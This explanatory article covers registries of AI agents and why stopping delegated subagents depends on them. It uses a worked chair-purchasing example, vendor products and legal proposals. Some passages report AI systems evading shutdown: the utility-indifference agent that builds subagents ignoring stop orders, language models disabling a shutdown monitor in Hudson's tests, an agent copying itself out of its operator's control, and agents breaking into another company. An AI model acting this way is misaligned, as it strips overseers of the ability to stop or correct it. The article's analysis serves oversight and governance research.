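# Registries of AI agents and the tasks delegated to them

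## What a registry of agents records, and why stopping agents depends on it

A registry of AI agents is a maintained record that shows, for each agent, at least the person or organisation it acts for, its task, the agent that started it and whether it is still running. Software companies already sell roughly this kind of record to businesses, and researchers have proposed others for regulators and the public. Registries are useful mainly because AI agents can start other agents, and nobody can stop an agent without knowing that it exists. A person who starts one agent in the morning may have thirty running by noon, most of them started by software.

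An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, without a person approving each step. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less a human specifies how to reach them. An image classifier therefore has very little agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has a good deal more.

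An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and its own context (the text and data it is working from). Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts, so an overseer learns little about what any one copy is doing from a record that names only the product. The counts below treat each instance as one agent, although deciding what to count is harder than this suggests.

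A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts in order to do part of a task. The parent may call a copy of itself through an API (an interface for software to use), or it may train or program a new agent. An agent's descendants are its subagents, their subagents, and so on.

Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and an operator, the organisation that runs it. If a shop uses an agent hosted by a software firm, the shop is the principal and the firm is the operator. A bank that runs its own agents is both. Some writers use "principal" more loosely. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies it to everyone with a claim on an agent's behaviour, including the developer and the end user, whose interests may conflict. A registry entry needs the narrower sense because it has to record whose task the agent is carrying out.

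The delegated task is the work that a principal gives an agent, or a parent agent gives a subagent, along with any limits on how to do it. The task usually gets narrower with each delegation, but the principal stays the same. An agent three levels below the shop still acts for the shop, even if its instructions came from other software and don't name the shop.

### Directories, inventories and legal registries

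The word "registry" is used for three different kinds of record. Many current products and drafts use it to mean a directory, which helps people and software find an agent to use. Microsoft's *Agent Registry* (2025), a design guide for systems with several agents, describes a directory that an orchestrating agent queries to find the agent best suited to the next step. Each entry needs at least a name and a description, and the guide recommends a name like "TravelBookingAgent" over one like "Bob".

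*Agent Registry (AREG)* (van Bussel, 2026) describes a more formal directory. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Each entry covers one published version of an agent's definition and records who published it, where to fetch it and, optionally, a signature for checking that nobody has altered it. The format has no field for a task, a parent or a running status. A publisher can "yank" a bad version, after which nobody may use it for new deployments, but the entry doesn't list the copies already running.

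An inventory is a record an operator keeps of its own agents in order to govern them. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* describes the registry in Agent 365, the company's management product for businesses, as a "unified inventory" of all agents operating in an organisation, including those from other vendors. When Microsoft (2025) announced the product, it promised customers a "single source of truth" that would eliminate blind spots. This is the vendor's own claim, and it doesn't establish how many agents such inventories miss in practice.

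A legal registry establishes who is responsible for an agent, much as a company register records who is behind a company. A court or regulator would use it to find the party to sue or fine. One entry could cover a whole family of agents, and it might stay accurate for years while thousands of descendants started and stopped. But because that entry wouldn't list the individual descendants, it would be nearly useless to someone trying to stop them right away.

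A business that offers an agent for hire wants it listed in a directory, because an unlisted agent gets no customers. The business has no such reason to list the agent in an inventory or a legal registry, where an entry brings only control and liability. A full directory is therefore poor evidence that businesses would list their agents in the other two.

Research on registries has mostly focused on what matters for a directory. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems, four of them built mainly for discovery and one, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for managing agents within an enterprise. It judged them on security, authentication, scalability and ease of maintenance, but not on the share of running agents that each system lists, which is the number that matters most for stopping agents.

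### Why a stop order needs the list of descendants

An operator can easily stop a single program by ending its process, but a task is harder to stop once an agent has delegated parts of it to subagents. Chan and colleagues note that preventing further harm may require intervening on the agent and every relevant subagent, and that the field lacked methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent.

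The problem predates the current products. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off, even though almost any goal gives it an incentive to keep running. One of the paper's conditions is that the system must preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down even as it creates new subsystems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

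They then showed how easily a design can fail this condition. The design, called utility indifference, gives an agent a normal goal and a shutdown goal, which takes over if somebody presses a stop button. It also adds a correction, so that the agent expects the same score either way and gains nothing by paying to prevent or provoke the press. Write N(a) for the score the agent expects from action *a* if nobody presses the button, and S(a) for its expected score on the shutdown goal if somebody does. The correction is

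f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

and after a press the agent therefore expects S(a) + f(a) = N(a). The shutdown score has cancelled out.

For example, suppose the agent can build subagents that obey stop orders, for a normal score of 100, or subagents that ignore them, for 101. On the shutdown goal, the obedient ones score 0 and the others −1,000. The correction adds 100 in the first case and 1,101 in the second, so the agent compares 100 with 101 and builds the subagents that ignore stop orders. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain in normal score and however large the shutdown penalty. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site and will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines halt on command. A variant of the technique by Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, avoids this failure but makes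 the agent act as if it held false beliefs, and the paper leaves the problem open.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later posed a narrower shutdown problem that leaves out subagents, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents alongside the original. In Thornley's version, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the condition on subagents.

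The most direct attempt to meet the condition is Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which gives a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself. In tests with three language models, each acting alone, stating the goal in this form cut the rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down from 73% to 1%. Hudson extends the method to descendants with a theorem that relies on penalising any action that creates an agent unwilling to accept correction or to pass that willingness on. The proof assumes that the set of such actions is already known. Hudson leaves a full definition of which actions create new agents outside the paper's scope, but suggests that in the short term the set could be approximated as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This approximation would miss an agent that starts an instance of another company's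 model through an API, because doing so involves no training.

Even if every descendant would stop when told, an overseer who does not know an agent exists can neither test whether it obeys stop orders nor send it one, so even a perfectly obedient subagent would keep working. Stopping every descendant therefore requires both a list of descendants, so that the overseer knows where to send the order, and corrigibility, so that the agents obey it.

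### A worked example with 25 agents

A furniture company wants 400 office chairs at no more than £120 each. It gives the task to a purchasing agent that a software firm runs for it. The purchasing agent starts 4 subagents, one for each sales region, and each of these starts 5 more, which negotiate with one supplier each. That makes 1 + 4 + 20 = 25 running agents. Then someone at the company notices that the order should have been for 40 chairs and asks the software firm to stop everything.

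The firm's registry lists 24 agents as "running". Twenty of them are running, and the other four are negotiators that have finished and been replaced. Five other running agents have no entry.

Completeness is the share of running agents that have an entry, here 20/25, or 80%. Correctness is the share of entries that match a running agent and describe it accurately. If all 20 descriptions are accurate, correctness is 20/24, or 83%. A stop order sent to every address in the registry reaches 20 agents and 4 addresses where nothing is running. The other 5 agents keep buying chairs because they never receive the order. Comparing only the totals, 24 entries and 25 agents, would not reveal these errors.

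In practice the firm would not know the figure of 25, so completeness is much harder to measure than correctness. To estimate correctness, the firm can call each listed agent and see which ones answer. Microsoft's design guide recommends a monitor that regularly contacts registered agents to check that they are running and that their details are current. Such a monitor will find the 4 dead entries but not the 5 missing agents, because it has no addresses for them. To find those, the firm needs independent evidence of what is running, such as bills for computing time.

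It also matters which five agents are missing, though completeness is 80% either way. If all five are negotiators, the company is left with five unwanted conversations with suppliers. If one is a regional agent, it keeps running after the stop order and can start new negotiators a minute later.

An entry for one of the negotiators might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 0017 |
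| Principal | The furniture company |
| Operator | The software firm |
| Task | Get a price for 400 chairs from one northern supplier, at most £120 each |
| Parent | Entry 0003 (regional agent, north) |
| Status | Running |
| Agent started | 10:14:05 |
| Entry created | 10:14:35 |
| Stop orders go to | The address of this instance |

An entry needs at least the principal, task, parent and status, and the other fields make it usable in a hurry. The parent field lets the firm rebuild the tree and stop only the northern branch. It also helps the firm find some gaps. If entry 0003 did not exist, the firm could tell that a regional agent was missing, because negotiators would still name it as their parent. The firm could not detect a missing negotiator this way, because negotiators have no subagents to name them as parent. If 3 of the 20 matching entries named the wrong parent, correctness would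 drop to 17/24, or 71%, and completeness would not change.

The two times in the sample entry give the third measure, update delay, which is the time between a change in an agent and the change in its entry, here 30 seconds. The effect of this delay depends on how fast agents start and finish. Suppose 10 negotiators start and 10 finish every minute. If each new entry appears 30 seconds late, about 5 running agents lack an entry at any moment. If the firm marks each finished agent as ended 24 seconds late, about 4 entries are out of date. Delay alone could therefore produce every error in the example, even if nobody is hiding anything. These errors clear up if no new agents start and the firm reads the list again half a minute later, but an agent that nobody ever enters stays missing.

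Each parent could pass a stop order to its own subagents without using the list, which works as long as every parent is still running and cooperates. If the northern regional agent has crashed, its five negotiators are orphans (agents still running after their parent has ended), and no parent remains to pass the order on. The firm could also cut off permissions. *Autonomy Under Law*, the legal scheme set out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), would let a principal revoke an agent's authority and so invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of subagents along the chain, without depending wholly on the agent's cooperation. This would cut off even unlisted negotiators if their credentials came down the chain. A negotiator using a supplier password from another source would keep its access, and the firm would need to know about that negotiator to do anything further.

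There are four competing views on how to respond. The first is that operators should keep inventories of their own agents, and the second is that they should register them with a public authority. The third relies mainly on identifiers that an agent presents in its dealings, so that the other party can check them; Chan and colleagues set out how these might work. The fourth relies on controls that take effect whether or not anyone has listed the agent. The views differ on what should count as one agent, whether those required to register tell the truth, whether a list can track a chain of delegation, how entries are kept up to date, and how many agents existing inventories miss.

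## The case for inventories kept by the organisation that runs the agents

The software firm in the furniture example starts the purchasing agent, issues its passwords and pays for the computers it runs on. The firm can write an entry when it starts an agent, and can act on that entry later by ending the process or withdrawing the passwords. A public authority would have to go through the firm to do either. That is the main reason for leaving the record with the operator, and the large cloud companies have built their products on the assumption that the operator will keep it.

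Microsoft Entra Agent ID, for example, gives agents identities for signing in to company systems, much as employees have accounts. An operator first sets up a blueprint, a template that fixes the permissions for a class of agents, and then creates identities from it. Microsoft claims that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". If all 20 negotiators had identities from one blueprint, disabling it should cut off even those with no registry entry. It would also cut off any negotiator from the same blueprint that was buying desks for another customer. Microsoft advises operators to give each agent instance its own identity, so that they can disable one alone. To choose the right one, the firm needs an inventory that records which identity is working on which task.

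A company that runs the platform can also block agents that aren't registered. Microsoft warned administrators in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* that agents registered only through its old interface would stop functioning unless someone re-registered them by 15 June 2026. A public authority, by contrast, would have to find the unregistered agent and then take action against whoever was responsible for it.

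The other argument for these inventories is privacy. The sample entry for a negotiator included the instruction to pay at most £120 per chair, and any supplier who could read that entry would quote £120. *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a launch article by Amazon's cloud-computing arm reposted by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, warns that descriptions of tools may include internal addresses or system design details that would help an attacker. An operator can keep all of this in a private inventory, but a public registry would have to leave much of it out, including some of what an overseer most needs to judge whether an agent is doing what it should.

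The operator also knows which of its employees should answer for an agent. Microsoft lets organisations assign each agent identity a human sponsor, and offers a workflow that transfers the sponsorship when that person changes jobs or leaves. Microsoft says this prevents "orphaned agents", meaning agents with no responsible person. The agents in the furniture example were orphaned in a different sense, because their parent agent had crashed, and a new sponsor would not help them.

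### What an entry contains

An entry in the AREG draft by van Bussel describes an agent in detail but doesn't describe any work. Each entry gives the publisher, the signature, a link to the agent's definition, the version number, the publication date and two identifiers, one for the agent across all its versions and one for the entry on this version. It can also include a contact for reporting abuse, search tags, the capabilities the agent requires, a link to a fuller profile, the licence and the reason for any withdrawal. Publishers can later change the tags, the contact and the profile link, but correcting the definition requires a new version and a new entry.

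All 20 negotiators would share one such entry, which would look the same if none of them were running. An operator could still borrow the draft's rule that a withdrawn entry stays readable, along with the reason for withdrawing it, so that a publisher cannot quietly remove a bad version from the history. The rule that servers must let anyone read entries without logging in would suit an inventory badly. The draft is also far from being a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted it, it expires on 3 February 2027, and operators of AREG servers certify their own conformance.

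AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August 2026 (AWS, 2026). Unlike an AREG server, it is a private catalogue for one organisation. According to AWS's *SDK for PHP V3*, a guide for programmers, anyone creating a record must name it, choose its type and registry, and supply a descriptor. An agent's descriptor is an agent card, which describes the agent's capabilities and skills and how to communicate with it. The card follows the format of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents. A description, display name, version and tags are optional.

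AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary* adds identifiers, the record's creation and last-update times, and a status. The status can be "draft", "pending approval", "approved", "rejected" or "deprecated", or one of a few other values for changes in progress. These values show where the record is in an approval process, not whether the agent is running. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes that process, in which a publisher writes the record, a curator approves or rejects it, and only approved records appear in searches.

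Rejecting a record therefore hides an agent without stopping it. The agent may already be running when the curator first reads about it, because AWS can also detect agents deployed on its own agent-hosting service and enter them as drafts. According to the launch article that HKU SPACE reposted, AWS was still planning to enforce the registry's decisions when somebody calls an agent.

Microsoft's equivalent is the registration record in Agent 365, which requires a display name and either an owner or an application that manages the agent. The record can also hold a description, the person or application that created the registration, the system the agent came from, its identifier and dates in that system, its Entra identity and blueprint, and an agent card. It has no field for a task, and Microsoft lists no relationships to other records. The interface is a test version that Microsoft does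 not support for production use. Microsoft says administrators can use a separate preview feature to bring in agents from Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks, so the inventory can at least cover agents from several vendors.

| Record | What one entry covers | Task | Parent and descendants | Meaning of status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREG draft (van Bussel) | A published version of a definition | No field | No field | Whether the publisher has withdrawn the version |
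| Agent Registry (AWS) | A deployed or published agent | No field | No field | Stage of approval |
| Agent 365 registration (Microsoft) | A deployed agent | No field | No field | No field |

The vendors' terms make this gap easy to miss. Microsoft defines an "agent instance" as "a specific deployed instance of an AI agent", meaning an agent that somebody has set up for use, whether or not any copy of it is running. In AWS's documentation, a record's "parent" is the registry that contains it. A buyer who saw "instance", "parent" and "status" in a feature list could easily expect a live tree of agents and get a catalogue instead.

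Suppose the software firm deploys three kinds of agent, for purchasing, for regions and for negotiating, and catalogues each kind as one entry. The catalogue has 3 entries while 25 agents are buying chairs, and the same 3 the next morning when none are. Measured against deployed agents, it is 100% complete. The firm could use it to find the owner of the negotiating agent and check whether anyone had reviewed that agent, but not to stop the five northern negotiators and leave the rest running.

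### Adding tasks and parents

An operator could add much of what is missing. AWS accepts custom records in any valid JSON, a common text format for data, and Microsoft's agent card is a flexible JSON field. The firm could so write a record for each running negotiator, with its task and parent, in its own format. It would have to build software to create and close these records, and other companies' tools would not work with the extra fields.

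Some of the information already exists elsewhere. Singh and colleagues describe tasks in the A2A protocol as long-lived objects, each with its own ID and a status such as "submitted", "working" or "input required". AWS's registry uses A2A's agent cards but has no field for tasks. An operator whose agents communicate through A2A could match tasks to agent cards to learn which listed agent is working on what. This would miss any subagent started outside A2A.

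Parents are harder to record because ordinary access controls tend to discard them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing policy engines, the software that decides whether to allow a request, are designed for a single requester. When a person delegates to one agent, which delegates to another, these engines typically keep only the most recent requester. If a negotiator asked for access to the price database, the engine would check the negotiator's permissions and ignore the regional agent and the furniture company it was acting for.

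Tallam's alternative is to check the whole chain. Write C₁ for what the first member of the chain may do, C₂ for the second, and so on. The last agent may then do only what every member may do:

authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Suppose the purchasing agent may ask for prices and place orders, while the regional agent may only ask for prices. By mistake, the regional agent gives a negotiator permission to do both. Asking for prices is the only action permitted to all three, so the system refuses the negotiator's order. The system must keep the chain of delegation to make this check, and the stored chains are also useful as an inventory. The firm could search them for the northern regional agent and find every descendant that had made a request, but not those that had yet to make one.

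So far, the evidence for this design covers only its individual components. Tallam's test implementation of the decision-making core limited authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, which suggests that speed is not an obstacle. Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

In one design pattern that Microsoft recommends for an orchestrating agent and its workers, each role gets one identity. Twenty negotiators with the same role could then share an identity, and the operator's sign-in records would not distinguish them. Microsoft also describes a variant with ephemeral (short-lived) identities, but according to its developer notes, *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, administrators cannot grant an agent permission to create agent identities. The variant is compatible with this restriction if separate software creates the identities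 when an orchestrator needs a worker. That software would be a good place to record each worker's parent and task, since it would create the identity of every new worker that has its own.

AWS plans to add dependency graphs, which would show what breaks if a particular agent goes down. These would help with maintenance, but they wouldn't trace how the tasks in one order for chairs were delegated from agent to agent. They would show that the regional agent depends on the negotiating agent, which is true whoever the customer is.

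### What the operator's record cannot settle

The case assumes that an operator knows which agents it is running. In a large company this is doubtful, because the people responsible for stopping an agent may not know it exists, even if the team that started it does. In the article that HKU SPACE reposted, Lauren Woods, chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, says that before the airline adopted AWS's registry, it had dozens of agents and tools scattered across its technology teams and no shared record of them. This is a customer's testimonial in a vendor's article, so it is weak evidence that the registry fixed the problem, but it is better evidence that the problem existed, because companies seldom volunteer that they had lost track of their own software.

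A registered agent may still have a poor entry. AWS's staff concede in the same article that approvers see only what the publisher provides, and that they lack evidence on security, compliance and whether a nearly identical agent already exists. A publisher who describes a purchasing agent as a "price comparison tool" may get it approved as one. Inside a company, such errors often come from carelessness, and reviewers can correct them. But after an accident, the operator, which controls the record, has a motive to make it look better.

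An inventory also covers only the agents that one organisation runs. If a negotiator hires another company's agent to arrange delivery, that agent and its descendants belong in the other company's inventory, if it has one. Microsoft's feature for importing agents doesn't help here, because it connects environments that the administrator's own organisation uses. Even the furniture company has limited control. It is the principal, but the software firm keeps the inventory and operates the controls, so the furniture company has to wait for the software firm to respond before the order can be stopped. A contract could give the furniture company direct access to the entries for its own tasks, and a company that delegates large purchases would be wise to ask for this.

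Suppliers are worse off. One might start making 400 chairs on a negotiating agent's instructions and then hear that nobody wants them. The supplier needs to know who the agent's principal is. The inventory lists the furniture company, but the supplier cannot read it. If the agent did not name the software firm either, the supplier does not know whom to ask. AWS plans public registries too, but as storefronts where customers and partners can browse a company's agents. The supplier might find the negotiating agent there without learning who had sent it.

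Defenders of operator inventories can reply that a private record can still be inspected. An auditor or a regulator could read the £120 limit without revealing it to suppliers, and could compare the entries with what the agents did. AWS already logs every action taken on its registry, so an auditor with the log can see whether somebody deleted or rewrote an entry after an accident. Tallam proposes going further, with a tamper-evident record of every decision to allow or refuse an agent's action, designed for auditors, regulators and incident responders. In the test implementation, the protection against tampering worked as designed.

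The reply is convincing for agents that are in the system, because the evidence exists, though an auditor may find it tedious to extract. Microsoft, for example, logs requests from agent identities as coming from applications, so an auditor has to match that log against a second log of sign-ins to pick out the agents. But an agent that the firm ran outside the system would leave nothing in the registry's log or in Tallam's decision records, so a clean audit of those records would not show that they were complete. To check that, the auditor would need evidence from an outside party, most obviously a cloud provider, which has the bills and can detect some of the agents it hosts, but an operator that uses its own computers has no such provider.

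Regulators' access is also useful only if the records contain enough detail. If the law required operators to hand over today's product records, a regulator investigating the chairs would receive a list of three deployed agents and their owners. The law would have to specify what the records contain, including each agent's task, parent, and start and end times, and how long operators must keep records of agents that no longer exist. It would also need to require common identifiers, so that an investigator could follow the delivery job from the software firm's records into the other company's.

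A regulator can use such a power only against an operator it has identified. If it starts its investigation with the buyer, the furniture company, it will find the software firm named in the company's contract. But if it starts with the supplier, it will have only an order and perhaps a return address, which give it no reason to investigate the software firm.

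## The case for registering agents with a public authority

The supplier who has started making 400 chairs cannot sue anybody without a name and an address for the court papers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that agents should have to register publicly so that people in this position can find both.

Companies already register with public authorities. A company that does business in an American state files an address there, along with the name of someone authorised to accept legal papers. A customer with a complaint can start a case by looking up the entry and serving the papers, without having to trace the shareholders or work out which employee made the mistake.

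Hadfield says it is a "glib answer" to tell the supplier to sue whoever sent the agent, because the supplier can't tell who that was. This problem was small while agents needed constant help. In mid-2025, OpenAI's Operator couldn't buy groceries until its user typed in a name and card details. Developers want to remove that step and let agents work alone for days. As an example, Hadfield uses a test that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set for future agents, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. An agent that managed it might sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and hire people, and any of the suppliers, warehouse owners or workers could end up with a claim against somebody they had never met.

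The information a registry entry must contain depends on liability law. If a legislature makes the user or the developer strictly liable (liable even without fault) for whatever an agent does, the entry has to name that person or company. If the law lets agents own property and be liable for their own debts, the entry has to show which assets belong to which agent. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will eventually allow this, as it did for companies, because tracing every deal back to individual members costs too much.

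Hadfield argues that private schemes can govern only their members and the parties to a transaction. An online marketplace, for example, could keep a register and require every agent that trades there to join it. But if a purchasing agent copied a rival's patented design into its order, the patent holder couldn't invoke the marketplace's rules, having never joined it.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed a registry run by third parties, which would issue agents with pseudonymous identifiers. Checking the registry would be optional, and they say the scheme would need no new legislation or government body. It could therefore start sooner than a public register. But Hadfield's own proposal makes registration effective by legally requiring everyone who deals with agents to check it, and the optional scheme drops that requirement.

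### How suspending a registration would work as an off-switch

Whoever makes a deal with an agent would have to check that it is registered. Employers already face penalties for hiring people without checking that they may work in the country, as do banks for opening company accounts without confirming that the company is registered. Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a similar duty in 2023 for commercial buyers of the most advanced AI models. Such a duty spreads enforcement across thousands of businesses and reaches foreign developers, who would have to register to sell. Hadfield now applies the idea to agents.

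With the chairs, it would work roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent gets an entry that names the company answerable for it.
2. Before accepting an order, each supplier's software looks up the entry and finds it valid.
3. The authority learns that the agent has broken the rules and marks the entry as suspended.
4. The next supplier to check sees the suspension and refuses the order, because accepting it would risk a penalty.
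5. Banks and couriers refuse too, and the agent can no longer do business, although nobody has touched the computer it runs on.

How quickly a suspension takes effect depends on how often counterparties check the registry. For models, Hadfield suggests that buyers might have to verify registration each time their software calls the model. If suppliers looked up an agent only once a day, a suspended agent could keep placing orders for up to 24 hours.

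A suspended agent is still running, and it can still do anything that doesn't require another party's agreement, such as deleting files or attacking a website. For example, OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face's agreement to break into the AI company in July 2026. Orders placed before the suspension also stand unless the law cancels them. If suppliers must refuse all dealings with a suspended agent, it can't withdraw its own orders, and someone at the furniture company has to telephone 20 suppliers to cancel them. Sellers in countries without this duty can keep dealing with the agent.

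An authority needs evidence before it cuts off a business, and gathering it will usually take longer than the few minutes the furniture company has to stop its agents. Suspension is therefore better suited to an agent that keeps breaking the rules than to one that has just placed an order with an extra zero. Hadfield's claim for suspension is more modest than the word "off-switch" suggests. The argument is that revoking an agent's registration would quickly end its economic value, which gives whoever profits from the agent a reason to train it properly and keep it within the law.

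### Werbach's three tiers

Another approach is to give deployers (the businesses that put agents to work) a reason to register. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes three levels of registration, modelled on company law, and expects them to attract deployers without a government mandate.

| Tier | What it demands | What it gives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Entry in the registry | A unique identifier that makes the agent visible to the legal system |
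| Standard | A record of defined attributes | Recognition as a distinct legal object, with legal protections for the deployer |
| Full | A surety bond and a contract for resolving disputes | Money that a claimant can reach and an agreed way of settling claims |

According to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the attributes in the standard tier include the agent's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. The main attraction is limited liability, which caps what an owner can lose. Courts could lift the cap if a deployer abused it, as they sometimes do with companies. In the full tier, the deployer also posts a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss. The deployer posts the bond through a smart contract, a program that releases funds when set conditions are met. Disputes are covered by a Ricardian contract,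 which both people and software can read.

The record would also help insurers, who can't price a policy for an agent without knowing what it does and who runs it. Werbach argues that registration would supply this information, and that the resulting insurance market would sustain the register. This prediction has not yet been tested in a real market.

The weak point is the use of limited liability as the reward for registering. It appeals to a deployer with assets to protect. But a fraudster doesn't want to be found, and a one-person firm with an empty bank account has little to lose in court, so neither has much reason to register.

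The standard tier could also leave a supplier worse off. Suppose one supplier makes all 400 chairs at £120 each and nobody pays the £48,000. If liability is limited to the agent's registered assets of £5,000, the supplier loses £43,000 despite knowing whom to sue. Only the full tier covers this loss, provided the bond is large enough.

### A registry that software can check

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* gives the most detailed account of how a counterparty would check an entry. It proposes a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It is meant to solve the problems of "thin" identity (tying an agent's actions to a human) and "thick" identity (telling one agent from another). In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they explain that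 they start with identity because courts can't decide who pays for what an agent did until they know which agent did it.

A national registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys. Each public key is paired with a private key, which the agent that manages the A-corp keeps secret. When the agent places an order, its software signs the order with the private key, and the supplier's software checks the signature using the public key from the registry. If the signature is valid, the signer held the private key and nobody has altered the order since it was signed. The supplier never learns the private key, so it can't forge orders from the A-corp.

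A bank can take days of phone calls and notarised documents to confirm that a person may speak for a company. Arbel and colleagues estimate that a check against their proposed registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. They haven't built the registry, but the estimate is plausible because web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way. Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates, reported answering more than 4 billion certificate status requests a day.

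The registry could also publish the limits of an agent's authority. An entry might allow an agent to deal in one class of asset but not another, to commit the A-corp to at most $10,000, or to act only until a certain date. An order outside these limits would fail the check. This would improve on company law, under which counterparties often have to guess what a human employee is authorized to agree to.

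The drawback is again privacy, since a supplier could work out the furniture company's top price per chair from a published limit of £48,000. The company could publish a limit of £100,000 instead, but then a faulty agent could commit it to more than twice what it meant to spend.

Arbel and colleagues expect some owners to register voluntarily, since cautious banks and suppliers will prefer customers they can sue. They give four reasons why this won't be enough:

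- Some victims never chose to deal with the agent. A pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI was driving had no chance to check anything.
- Agents can lie about belonging to an A-corp. A careful bank would test the signature, but other people would fall for it, as they do for phishing emails.
- Some counterparties want anonymity, such as money launderers and buyers of illegal goods.
- Others would rather not look. Checking costs money and may drive customers away, and a seller who never checked can claim not to have known.

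These are also good objections to relying on Werbach's rewards. Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy close to Hadfield's. Agents that take economically significant actions would have to be registered and show credentials, which businesses and platforms would have to verify. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. People buying things for themselves would face no new checks.

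A mandate works well against sellers who would rather not check the registry, because they can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. It does less for a pedestrian hit by a vehicle, who still has nothing to check before the accident. In that case, the law has to rely on the owner having registered the vehicle and on the vehicle leaving enough evidence to identify its registry entry.

The A-corp scheme would also hinder an agent that copied itself out of its operator's control, because the copy would have to buy computing power. A seller of computing gets legal protection when it deals with an A-corp, but none when it deals with an unregistered copy. Requiring sellers to check registration would strengthen this effect and give an off-switch its best chance of stopping the agent itself and not just its business. The requirement would be much less effective against the 25 agents buying chairs,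 because the software firm pays for their computing in its own name and the cloud provider sees one customer in good standing.

Making the agent's company a legal person is more contentious than registering it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) excerpts a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing agents. Rajagopalan notes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has human owners but does not need a human to run it. This is a strong objection to the A-corp but not to registration, because a register could require every entry to name a human officeholder.

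### What the law requires now

Existing law requires much less than any of these proposals would. When Hadfield surveyed the field, the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, while China had one for algorithms and chatbots.

The European Union's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, providers must register themselves and any system that falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, before putting the system on the market or into service. They must also register systems on that list that they have assessed as not high-risk. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month in The National Law Review. The database is therefore unlikely to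 list even all the systems it was designed for.

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems was not designed to list agents. An agent that buys office furniture would need no entry, because that isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. An agent that screened job applicants would probably need one, but the entry would cover the product and its provider, not each running copy or the subagents it started. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that most agents probably fall outside Annex III and that nothing links a registered system's actions to its entry. National digital identity schemes don't cover agents either, because they verify people and, in some countries, organisations. Vietnam may be the first to include software, under a draft law that reached the National Assembly in October 2026 and would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner's.

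According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina and Delaware have both proposed giving agents a legal form similar to the A-corp. Delaware introduced its proposal in July 2026, and a bill from President Javier Milei was before Argentina's Congress in late August. Neither had become law by then.

*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the Delaware entity, the artificial intelligence company or AIC, as a company whose daily affairs an AI agent manages. Its single member, a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would not owe the AIC's debts, except after failing to fund it or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The AIC would have to keep a log of its activities. It could operate only inside a trial scheme that a committee controls and that ends after 30 months, and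 it could not engage in banking. Both writers have an interest in the proposal. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind the proposal.

Officials could suspend an AIC or revoke its authorisation, which resembles Hadfield's off-switch. Unlike in Hadfield's proposal, the AIC itself is responsible for informing its counterparties. It must tell them that it is part of a trial, when the trial ends and how to complain, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention no duty on counterparties to check its status. If a suspended AIC continued trading without disclosing its suspension, its suppliers might not find out.

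### Whether these registers would include subagents

Most of these schemes aren't designed to list the five agents that the stop order missed in the furniture example. The EU database lists products, and the Delaware scheme authorises companies. Hadfield wants agents to register but gives no rule for the copies and subagents they start. Werbach's full tier would be a poor fit for negotiators that last a few minutes each, because each would need its own bond.

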